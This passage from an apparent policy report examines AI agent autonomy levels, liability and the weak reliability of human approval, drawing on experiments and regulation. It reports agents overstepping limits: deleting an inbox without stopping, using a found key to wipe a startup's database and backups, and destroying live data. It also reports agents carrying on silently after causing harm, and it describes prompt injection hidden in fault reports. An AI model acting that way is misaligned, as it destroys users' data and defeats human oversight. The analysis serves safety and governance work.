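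A human approver may not add much safety either. Feng and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", in which users approve actions without proper thought. They conclude that an agent that can make money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval to do so. If so, the boundary between L4 and L5 is a poor place for a major legal duty unless the rule also covers the quality of the approval.

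### Liability by level

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, is the most direct proposal for tying liability to autonomy. It developed from a 2024 workshop paper that proposed an "autonomy scale" for discussing liability. Its five levels depend on how general the agent's work is, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and which tools and environments the agent can reach. As the level rises, liability moves from the user towards the developers, including those who built the underlying model and the software around it.

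The reasoning is attractive because a court in a negligence case asks whether someone took reasonable care, which depends on what they could control. The shop's engineer could have refused a bad deployment but had little influence over how the agent wrote the code. Interface also expects levels to create a good incentive. If the most autonomous agents carried a higher standard of care, developers might prefer to offer Level 3 or 4 agents that ask before making payments. Strict liability might suit Level 5 and perhaps some Level 4 agents.

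Interface's brief is inconsistent about where liability starts to shift away from the user. Its summary puts the start at Levels 3 and 4, but its main text leaves liability with the user up to Level 3 and shifts it only at Levels 4 and 5. The shop's agent could be placed at Level 3 or Level 4, because Interface associates user approvals with both. If the engineer approves a change that deletes customers' orders, that placement could decide whether the shop or the developer pays most of the compensation.

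Interface also recognises that if less control always meant less liability, a careless company could protect itself by choosing the most autonomous agent on the market. Its brief therefore recommends that neither side should be "fully off the hook", and that users should remain responsible for choosing and overseeing an agent with care. That is sensible, but a court would then have to examine what both sides did, as the jury did in the Benavides case, and the agent's autonomy level would do much less to determine who is liable.

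### Interface's account of the British law

Interface presents the British law on self-driving vehicles as a precedent for its levels, but its description is wrong in two important ways.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a single pass-or-fail test that doesn't use the SAE levels, and some Level 3 features would fail it. Interface instead reports that the law relies on levels of autonomy and treats autonomy as a spectrum, and it links the Act especially to SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5.

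Second, Interface at one point reverses the meaning of "in charge". It writes that users are liable under the Act when they are in charge of the vehicle, and infers that users should be liable for Level 1 to 3 agents because they are "in charge" of them. But the Act protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, as Interface correctly explains elsewhere in the same brief.

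The general principle holds despite these errors. British law moves responsibility to the company when its equipment is in control, and a similar rule for AI agents could be fair. But the British rule applies only after the government has examined the vehicle and authorised the feature. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no comparable system of authorisation. Unless someone creates one, the developer would set an agent's level, or a court would set it after the harm had happened.

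### Whether two assessors would agree

A scale could also give people a common language. A shop that bought an L4 agent would know it needed staff to approve the agent's actions. An insurer could compare claims for L3 and L4 agents and set premiums to match. A court could ask what careful users and developers normally do at a given level. All three could start without a long technical study of the agent.

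Regulating agents by autonomy level works only if different people give the same agent the same level. Liu and colleagues admit that users of their framework may interpret it differently. In one of their own examples, a typical transaction agent executes purchases and payments, yet they give it the lowest score for "action authority", which their rubric defines as being for agents that only read or advise. The top score in the same rubric is for "full transaction execution authority". If a second assessor chose that score, the agent would move from the medium-risk tier to the high-risk tier and face the strictest controls.

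The proposals for measuring autonomy are at an early stage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave the choice of measurements for all their ratings to further research, and Interface calls defining the levels in practice a key challenge. Lassiter and Bent found no standard repository of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics, so they created a public collection. ExxonMobil's researchers want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions, but they leave studying how reviewers' judgements vary to future work. None of the five proposals reports a test in which several people independently classified the same agents.

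Such a test would be fairly cheap. Two reviewers could each classify 20 agents without consulting each other. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of agents on which the two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose each reviewer puts half of the agents at L3 and half at L4, and they agree on 14 of the 20. Then p_o is 0.7 and p_e is 0.5, so kappa is 0.4. A developer who disliked its agent's level would then have about a 30% chance of getting a different one from the other reviewer.

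## Whether human supervision and approval of AI agents work

Even if all assessors agree that an agent is human-gated, the safety this adds depends on how often the person approving its actions refuses harmful ones. Companies and universities have begun to measure this rate, mostly among programmers, who adopted agents early.

### How people use a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents from two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. To protect privacy, the records were classified by Claude rather than by Anthropic's staff.

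At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

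Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. If so, the same product changes from human-gated to supervised as its user gains experience. But interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. People most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

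Watching an agent through its longest turns also takes more time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

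### What a company can't see in its logs

Anthropic can see that a user clicked "approve", but not whether the user read the request. It also can't see whether a customer's staff checked the agent's work later, or reliably distinguish real actions from tests. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. The data cover only one company's customers, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering.

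Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It sells agents that work for long periods, and it argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users approve AI agents' requests without thinking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex. That may be true, but if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them.

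For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action such as running a command can do damage that never shows up in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, so awareness of the danger may not be enough to make people careful.

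The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and some of the actions they approved without careful review may have been harmless. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported giving more scrutiny to requests that were riskier, unexpected or in a less familiar setting.

Wu and colleagues also found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. An autonomy level for a product would miss this variation. They had planned to ask about autonomy using the five user roles proposed by Feng and colleagues, but switched to a simpler scale because people who tried out the survey found the options slow and difficult to interpret.

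### How often people refuse a harmful action

Researchers have to know which requests are harmful to measure attention directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

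Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This fits the idea that people tire of reading prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and some of those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Developers might take more care with their own projects than these testers did in a practice environment. Anthropic also used the result to support a product decision. In August it began making "auto mode", in which software reviews actions instead of the user, the default for new sessions on several plans. The software blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

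Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, though, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

People did much better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven on average.

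Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, faced only 18 requests, and had a reason to object to more than a third of them. Some of the extra actions were also a matter of taste. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but a traveller might welcome.

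### Mistakes that look like finished work

Supervision often means checking what an agent has done. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. In one, a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

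Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the automatic checks in 37 of those 43 cases, but many of the extra checks, such as running the supplied example again, were too general to expose the fault. In five cases, participants produced a result that revealed the fault but did not recognise it. A log of their activity would therefore have been poor evidence of oversight.

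Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, observed that developers sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the fault as on those where they didn't. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice may also have helped.

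An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a hidden fault came directly after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had done one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But drivers also became less attentive as they got used to cars that usually steered well.

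People also miss mistakes when they use agents for web research. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside the state, which affects the price. One participant spotted this only because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

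The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 people used both this display and the ordinary one. They found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a real gain in accuracy, but it shows that a display people like may also make them too confident.

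### What the request shows

An approval request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. Suppose a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains every individual invoice.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of presenting approval requests. Each of 80 volunteers used one of the four to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

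| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

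More information helped considerably. Stating the consequence brought a further gain, but with 20 people per group that gain could be due to chance. Participants also found the two most detailed versions much more demanding than the short description. Even with the best version, they approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all requests in the experiment were harmful, and reviewers who rarely see a harmful request may well do worse.

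### Two hundred requests a day

A simple calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose an agent makes 200 approval requests a day, one of which is harmful. If the reviewer catches a share c of harmful requests, and there are h of them a day, the expected number that get through in a month of 20 working days is

20 × h × (1 − c).

The table uses invented catch rates, though the lowest is close to what Anthropic measured late in its testers' sessions.

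| Arrangement | Requests a day | Harmful requests a day | Catch rate | Harmful actions approved a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired reviewer | 200 | 1 | 5% | 19 |
| Fairly attentive reviewer | 200 | 1 | 50% | 10 |
| Very careful reviewer | 200 | 1 | 90% | 2 |
| Tired reviewer with five such agents | 1,000 | 5 | 5% | 95 |
| Very careful reviewer who sees only the riskiest requests | 10 | 1 | 90% | 2 |

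A company could truthfully call all five arrangements human-gated, even though one lets through almost 50 times as many harmful actions as another. The approval rate would not show the difference, because if neither reviewer refuses anything harmless, the very careful one approves 99.6% of 200 requests and the tired one almost 100%.

Human reviewers who catch 90% of an agent's harmful actions may miss too many. If the agent attempts one harmful action on each of 20 working days in a month, and each is caught or missed independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a badly formatted report, but not if it is the loss of the customer database.

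The last two rows with a 90% catch rate give the same result but require very different amounts of work. Hossain and colleagues measured 33.2 seconds per decision for their most detailed display. At that rate, 200 requests take almost two hours a day, and ten take under six minutes. A company is much more likely to find someone who can stay careful for six minutes than for two hours.

However, the last row is accurate only if the harmful request is always among the ten selected. If it is selected only 80% of the time, the overall catch rate falls to 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and 5.6 harmful actions a month get through.

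Harmful requests are probably much rarer than one in 200 for most agents. That reduces the damage, but it also means that the reviewer approves more harmless requests between harmful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions to a person. The paper did not study real reviewers, so the best number of requests in practice depends on how fast people tire.

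### An inbox and a company database

Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

The agent was human-gated only by an instruction, and it already had the access it needed to delete messages. It was also supervised, since its user was there and told it to stop. An assessor who relied on the instruction would probably have placed the agent at the approver level on the scale by Feng and colleagues, which would have been falsely reassuring. It would have been more useful to ask whether the email account itself prevented deletion without the user's approval.

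The second incident happened in April 2026 at a start-up called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' community site, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor found an access key in the company's code during a routine task. According to the post, the agent used the key to reach the live database, then deleted the database and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

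Nine seconds is very little time for a developer, even one watching the screen, to read a command, realise that it affects the live database and stop it. Yet a company could describe a Cursor agent as supervised because developers can watch it work. In this case, the agent also had much wider access than its task required. An autonomy level based on the task or the developer's role would not have revealed this, but a search for keys stored in the code might have.

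In another case, an autonomy level could have given a useful warning. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. The agent was apparently unsupervised, and anyone who knew that and knew about its access should have been worried.

Agents also make mistakes about what they have access to. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data.

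News reports can't show how often oversight fails, because cases where it works, such as a developer refusing a deletion, go unreported. They can show what the damage looks like. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated weaknesses as well as actual losses. Among the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. Among those that described the agent's reaction, 68% had the agent carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong, so a supervisor can't rely on the agent to report a problem. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but only after it had happened.

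### Fewer requests that are easier to judge

Supporters of human approval can reply that most of these failures come from asking too often and explaining too little. On this view, an agent should ask rarely, only before actions that nobody can undo, and give the reviewer enough information to decide. Some evidence supports each part of this view.

If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible is typical, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would need approval for only one or two of them. Testers refused a larger share of requests early in their sessions, which suggests that people pay more attention when they have seen fewer requests.

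But asking people for approval less often is not enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. Yet the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who reviewed each action individually. The group that set rules had chosen "ask" for 81% of them, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it was asked about. Setting the rules may have made people feel that the system was already protecting them, though Yan did not test this explanation.

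The evidence is stronger for giving people better information about what they are approving. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most detailed display cut harmful approvals by more than half compared with a short description. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that users were better at spotting danger in plans, but it does suggest that they read them.

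*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval as one way to reduce reviewers' fatigue. Plan approval works less well when an agent encounters something unexpected. A developer at PocketOS could have approved a sensible plan for the routine task without knowing that the agent would find a key to the live database.

Agents also need to ask for approval less often when more of their actions can be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. Agents detected and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. The file system can't take back a sent email or a leaked password, so actions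 with such effects still need approval in advance.

Software can do much of the work of deciding which actions are serious enough to require a person, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic's reviewing software missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the software is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

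Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations and refer a case to a person when it lacks the evidence to decide. The reviewer would then get fewer but harder requests, and the study's experiment did not test how well people judge them.

A company could measure how often its reviewers catch dangerous requests by occasionally showing them one that will never run, as Anthropic did with its testers. It would need a fair number of these, because with 100 planted requests and a catch rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If it repeated the test every few months, it could also see whether its reviewers were becoming less careful.

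## Rules and descriptions of AI agents that do without levels

In the European Union, an AI agent's legal duties depend mainly on what the agent is for. An agent that screens job applications will face much stricter rules than one that repairs an online shop's software, even if an employee approves everything the screening agent does and nobody watches the repair agent.

### Purpose and harm in the EU's AI Act

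The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", but it does not list the levels. The phrase means only that the system has some independence from people, and it helps to decide whether a program is an AI system. The IMO's definition of an autonomous ship uses "to a varying degree" in much the same way, and it does not list levels either.

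Most of the duties depend on whether a system is "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because the Act lists its use. The listed uses include recruitment and decisions about public benefits.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a system's risk class depends on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider, usually the developer, describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This matters for agents because companies sell many of them for almost any office task. If a provider presents its agent as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. For example, a provider whose advertisements show its agent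 sorting CVs could not avoid the high-risk class by excluding recruitment in its terms of service.

A customer can also change an agent's class by using it for a new purpose. Suppose the online shop buys its maintenance agent as an ordinary software tool, and a manager then has it rate engineers by how quickly they close fault reports. Evaluating workers is on the Act's list, so the shop could then have the duties of a provider.

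Adding a human approver does not lower a system's risk class under the EU AI Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft guidelines as saying that a provider can't earn a "low risk" label for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". According to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, this is because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is a duty that follows from the high-risk class, so adding it can't remove a system from that class. On most autonomy scales, by contrast, a company can move its agent down a level by adding an approval step.

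A narrow exception covers listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as purely preparatory work. An agent that only converts CVs to a common file format might qualify, and how people use its output can help show that it does.

Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among agents either. If one agent collects CVs, another scores them and a third writes the rejection letters, the Commission would assess all three as one system. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that only separable parts doing strictly procedural or preparatory work could fall outside the rules. The purpose of such a group is much easier to identify than its autonomy level.

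However, a list of uses works better for harm from decisions about people than for harm from access to computer systems. Software maintenance for a shop isn't on the list, so an agent that could damage the shop's customer database would probably not count as high-risk. Other laws would still apply, including data protection law. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* describes a "layered and overlapping" set of them.

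### Where autonomy still counts in the Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, but the Act has no scale for measuring autonomy. The provider of a recruitment agent that works overnight would have to justify its own oversight arrangement.

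The Act has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Autonomy also appears in Annex XIII, which concerns the general-purpose models that agents run on. When the Commission decides whether such a model poses "systemic risk", it can consider the model's autonomy alongside the computing power used to train it, the tools it can use and how many customers it has. The decision affects the developer's duties but doesn't assign a level to agents built with the model.

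Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also created new prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says in its summary *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the basic approach is unchanged.

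Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. According to *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, the Commission's guidance names agents as an example of such systems. An agent that communicates only with other machines falls outside this duty, however autonomous it is.

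The European Commission has not tried to place AI agents on a scale. In its FAQ entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it says that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently and that the boundary between agents and other AI is still evolving. Steptoe reports that the Commission does not regard agents as a separate category under the Act.

### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

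Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, separates two things that autonomy levels often mix. An agent's "action-space" is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. Its "autonomy" is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent:

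| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Can list files, but needs approval to read one | Can browse the web and change files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Can read any file to find a fault, but can't change anything | Can browse the web, write code, test it and deploy it independently |

An autonomy scale would rank the agent at the bottom left above the one at the top right, even though the first can't change any files and the second could do serious damage if an engineer approved the wrong step.

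IMDA assesses risk by how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Autonomy counts towards likelihood because it makes an agent less predictable, as do the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. Severity depends on other factors, such as whether the agent handles sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible.

IMDA also describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from the user roles of Feng and colleagues, but it does not number them or attach legal duties to them. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

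US standards work on agents is voluntary too. In 2023 the standards agency NIST published a general framework for managing AI risk, in which it asks organisations to monitor their systems continuously and adapt their controls. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for AI, with separate sets for single agents and for groups of agents. In early 2026 it began a standards initiative for agents and asked for advice on how to secure them. This work is more about protecting agents and controlling their access than about ranking them by autonomy.

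None of these documents assigns numbered autonomy levels to agents. Only the AI Act is binding, and it covers only the EU, so another country or an industry regulator could still have a rule that uses such levels.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

A more direct way to control an agent is to limit its access. When the shop's agent tries to delete a customer's account, the database checks whether the agent's login has permission to delete. If it doesn't, the command fails, regardless of the agent's goal or instructions.

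IMDA prefers this kind of limit to a written instruction such as "never delete accounts", which an agent may misread or ignore. In its guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through chat apps, IMDA likewise recommends that the computer system enforce approvals where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its instructions. System enforcement would have helped the researcher whose agent deleted her emails after she had told it to confirm first.

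IMDA's other recommendations resemble the rules that companies apply to staff. An agent should have only the access its task needs, ideally for a limited time. It should have its own identity, so that the logs show which agent did what and who is responsible for it. A user should not be able to give an agent more access than the user has. The drug company MSD applies a similar limit to agents that come with software it buys, and by default keeps each one inside its vendor's product.

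But an agent can misuse access it needs. The shop's agent must be able to edit code, and no permission setting can allow good edits while blocking bad ones. Access limits are also hard to set for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they can do almost anything a person could do with a browser.

### Approval by type of action

Companies can also decide which actions need a person's approval. IMDA suggests requiring it for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual ones such as opening a database the agent has never needed before. Users can add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

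Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, did this for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, subject to audits every two weeks |
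| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new live versions | Nothing |

These tiers classify actions, so the agent may take actions from both of the first two tiers within an hour. The numbering also runs in the opposite direction to most autonomy scales, since the agent has the least freedom in Tier 3.

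The scores still depend on judgement. Dayos considers everything in Tier 1 fully reversible, including access requests. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but an employee who has already copied a confidential file will still have the copy when the auditor checks two weeks later.

### Profiles that change with use

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes a profile with three dimensions: who makes the decisions, how independently the system operates, and who is responsible for the results. A program that checks bank transactions for fraud might run all day without help but only flag suspicious payments for a person to examine. If the bank lets it block payments, it has much more authority and needs stronger safeguards, even though it operates no more independently than before.

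Engin and Hand want organisations to keep measuring, because authority can shift without any change to the software. Their example is a medical system that officially only advises doctors, but in effect makes the decisions if doctors almost never overrule it. The shop could watch for the same shift. If its engineer rejected 15% of the agent's releases in January and 1% in June, the shop should find out whether the agent improved or the engineer stopped reading the requests.

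Engin and Hand would keep categories. Doctors combine height and weight into body mass index and use thresholds of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". Officials could set thresholds for agents in a similar way and adjust them as the technology changes. Engin and Hand recognise that frequent adjustments would cause confusion, since a company needs to know which rules will apply next year. A more basic difficulty is that an agent's authority is much harder to measure than height or weight.

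### A safety argument that a reviewer can attack

Developers can also make a safety case before deploying an agent, as the planned UN regulation on automated driving would require of car manufacturers. A reviewer then looks for mistakes in the safety case's argument.

The shop might claim that its agent can't cause a loss of customer data lasting more than an hour. It could support this with two further claims. The agent's login can't delete records, which engineers have confirmed by trying. If the agent corrupts records in some other way, the shop can restore them from a backup, and its last five practice restores took between 35 and 50 minutes.

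A good reviewer would ask whether the agent can access the backups, a question that knowing its autonomy level wouldn't prompt. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's backups along with its database, so the shop's argument would fail if the same login gave access to its database and its backups.

The weakness of a safety case is that the company chooses which risks to address. The shop could write a careful case about data loss and never mention data leaks. The MASS Code reduces this problem for ships by requiring the owner to test certain things, including the system's response to unexpected inputs and faults, and its fallback states.

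### The maintenance agent in the ship code's format

The IMO's record for an autonomous ship combines several of these methods in a standard form. Along with the table of functions, it has sections for the ship's limits, its fallback states, its contingency plans and any deviations from existing rules. The Code also lists changes that require an extra survey, such as a software update that may affect security or stability, or a new remote control centre.

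The shop could use a shorter version for its agent. The limits here are invented, but an engineer could enforce or check all of them:

| Function | Who acts | Who supervises | Limits | Fallback | Change that forces a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read fault reports | Agent | Engineer checks a sample each week | Reports from staff only | Pass the report to an engineer | Agent starts reading customers' messages |
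| Edit code | Agent | Checking software | Works on a separate copy that contains no passwords or access keys | Discard the copy | Access to another program's code |
| Run tests | Agent | Testing software | Isolated computer, invented customer data, no internet | Shut down the computer | Use of real customer data |
| Deploy new version | Agent, after approval | Engineer approves each release and stays on duty for an hour | One release at a time, in working hours | Restore the old version if errors exceed 2% of page requests | Software takes over the approval, or the engineer takes on another agent |
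| Change customer database | Agent, after approval | Engineer approves each change | Up to 100 records, no deletions, backup first | Undo the change and block the agent's login | Higher record limit, or permission to delete |

The shop would have to review the whole table for any new model or tool, because either could affect every row. It also needs a fallback for the agent as a whole, as a ship does. If the agent behaves strangely in several functions at once, an engineer could cancel all its access and finish the repair by hand.

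### What an inspector learns from the table

This agent is at L4, the approver level, on Feng and colleagues' scale. An inspector who knows only the level can expect a person to approve the most consequential actions. The table lists which actions those are, who approves them, and what happens if the approver makes a mistake.

The inspector can also test the entries. They can log in as the agent and try to delete a record, or submit a fault report with a hidden instruction to copy the customer list and see how far the agent gets. They can also release a deliberately faulty version in a test copy of the shop and check that the old version comes back. If the inspector had only the agent's level, the obvious test would be whether the agent waits for approval.

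A reader can see some weaknesses from the written description alone. Restoring the old version repairs the website but can't recall the wrong invoices that the faulty version has already emailed to customers. The same engineer approves releases and database changes, so the shop needs a plan for when that engineer is on holiday. If the shop later lets the agent delete accounts, the agent remains at L4, but the last row of the table requires a review.

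The table does not show whether the engineer reads the requests before approving them. The shop could add how many requests the engineer receives each day and how many planted harmful requests the engineer refused in the latest test. Without these figures, "Engineer approves each change" could mislead an inspector as easily as "L4".

Like the ships' records, these tables would also be harder to sort than levels, at least without software and a common format.

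### Where agents differ from ships and cars

The method assumes that a system can detect when it has reached its limits. A ship can measure visibility and wind, and nobody deliberately disguises the weather. But an attacker can hide instructions for an AI agent in an ordinary-looking fault report, a technique called prompt injection, which the agent cannot reliably detect.

Ships can be attacked too. The Code requires a way to cut the connection to a shore control centre if someone breaks into it. The ship then enters a fallback state or another control station takes over. But this depends on somebody noticing the break-in, and in the shop, the attack could arrive through a normal channel without setting off any alarm.

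IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps where untrusted data can travel. At the shop, a customer might send a complaint that contains hidden instructions, and an employee might paste it into a fault report that the agent reads. The limit "reports from staff only" therefore doesn't keep outsiders' text away from the agent. The ban on deletions would still hold, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

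Agents also change much faster than ships. The shop might adjust its agent's model, instructions or tools five times a week. If each change needed a two-hour review, the reviews would take about 500 hours a year, almost a third of one engineer's working time. The shop would have to agree in advance which changes need only automatic tests. Rewording an instruction might be one, though even that can alter an agent's behaviour unexpectedly. The supplier might also update the model without telling the shop, and the shop would then not know that a review was due.

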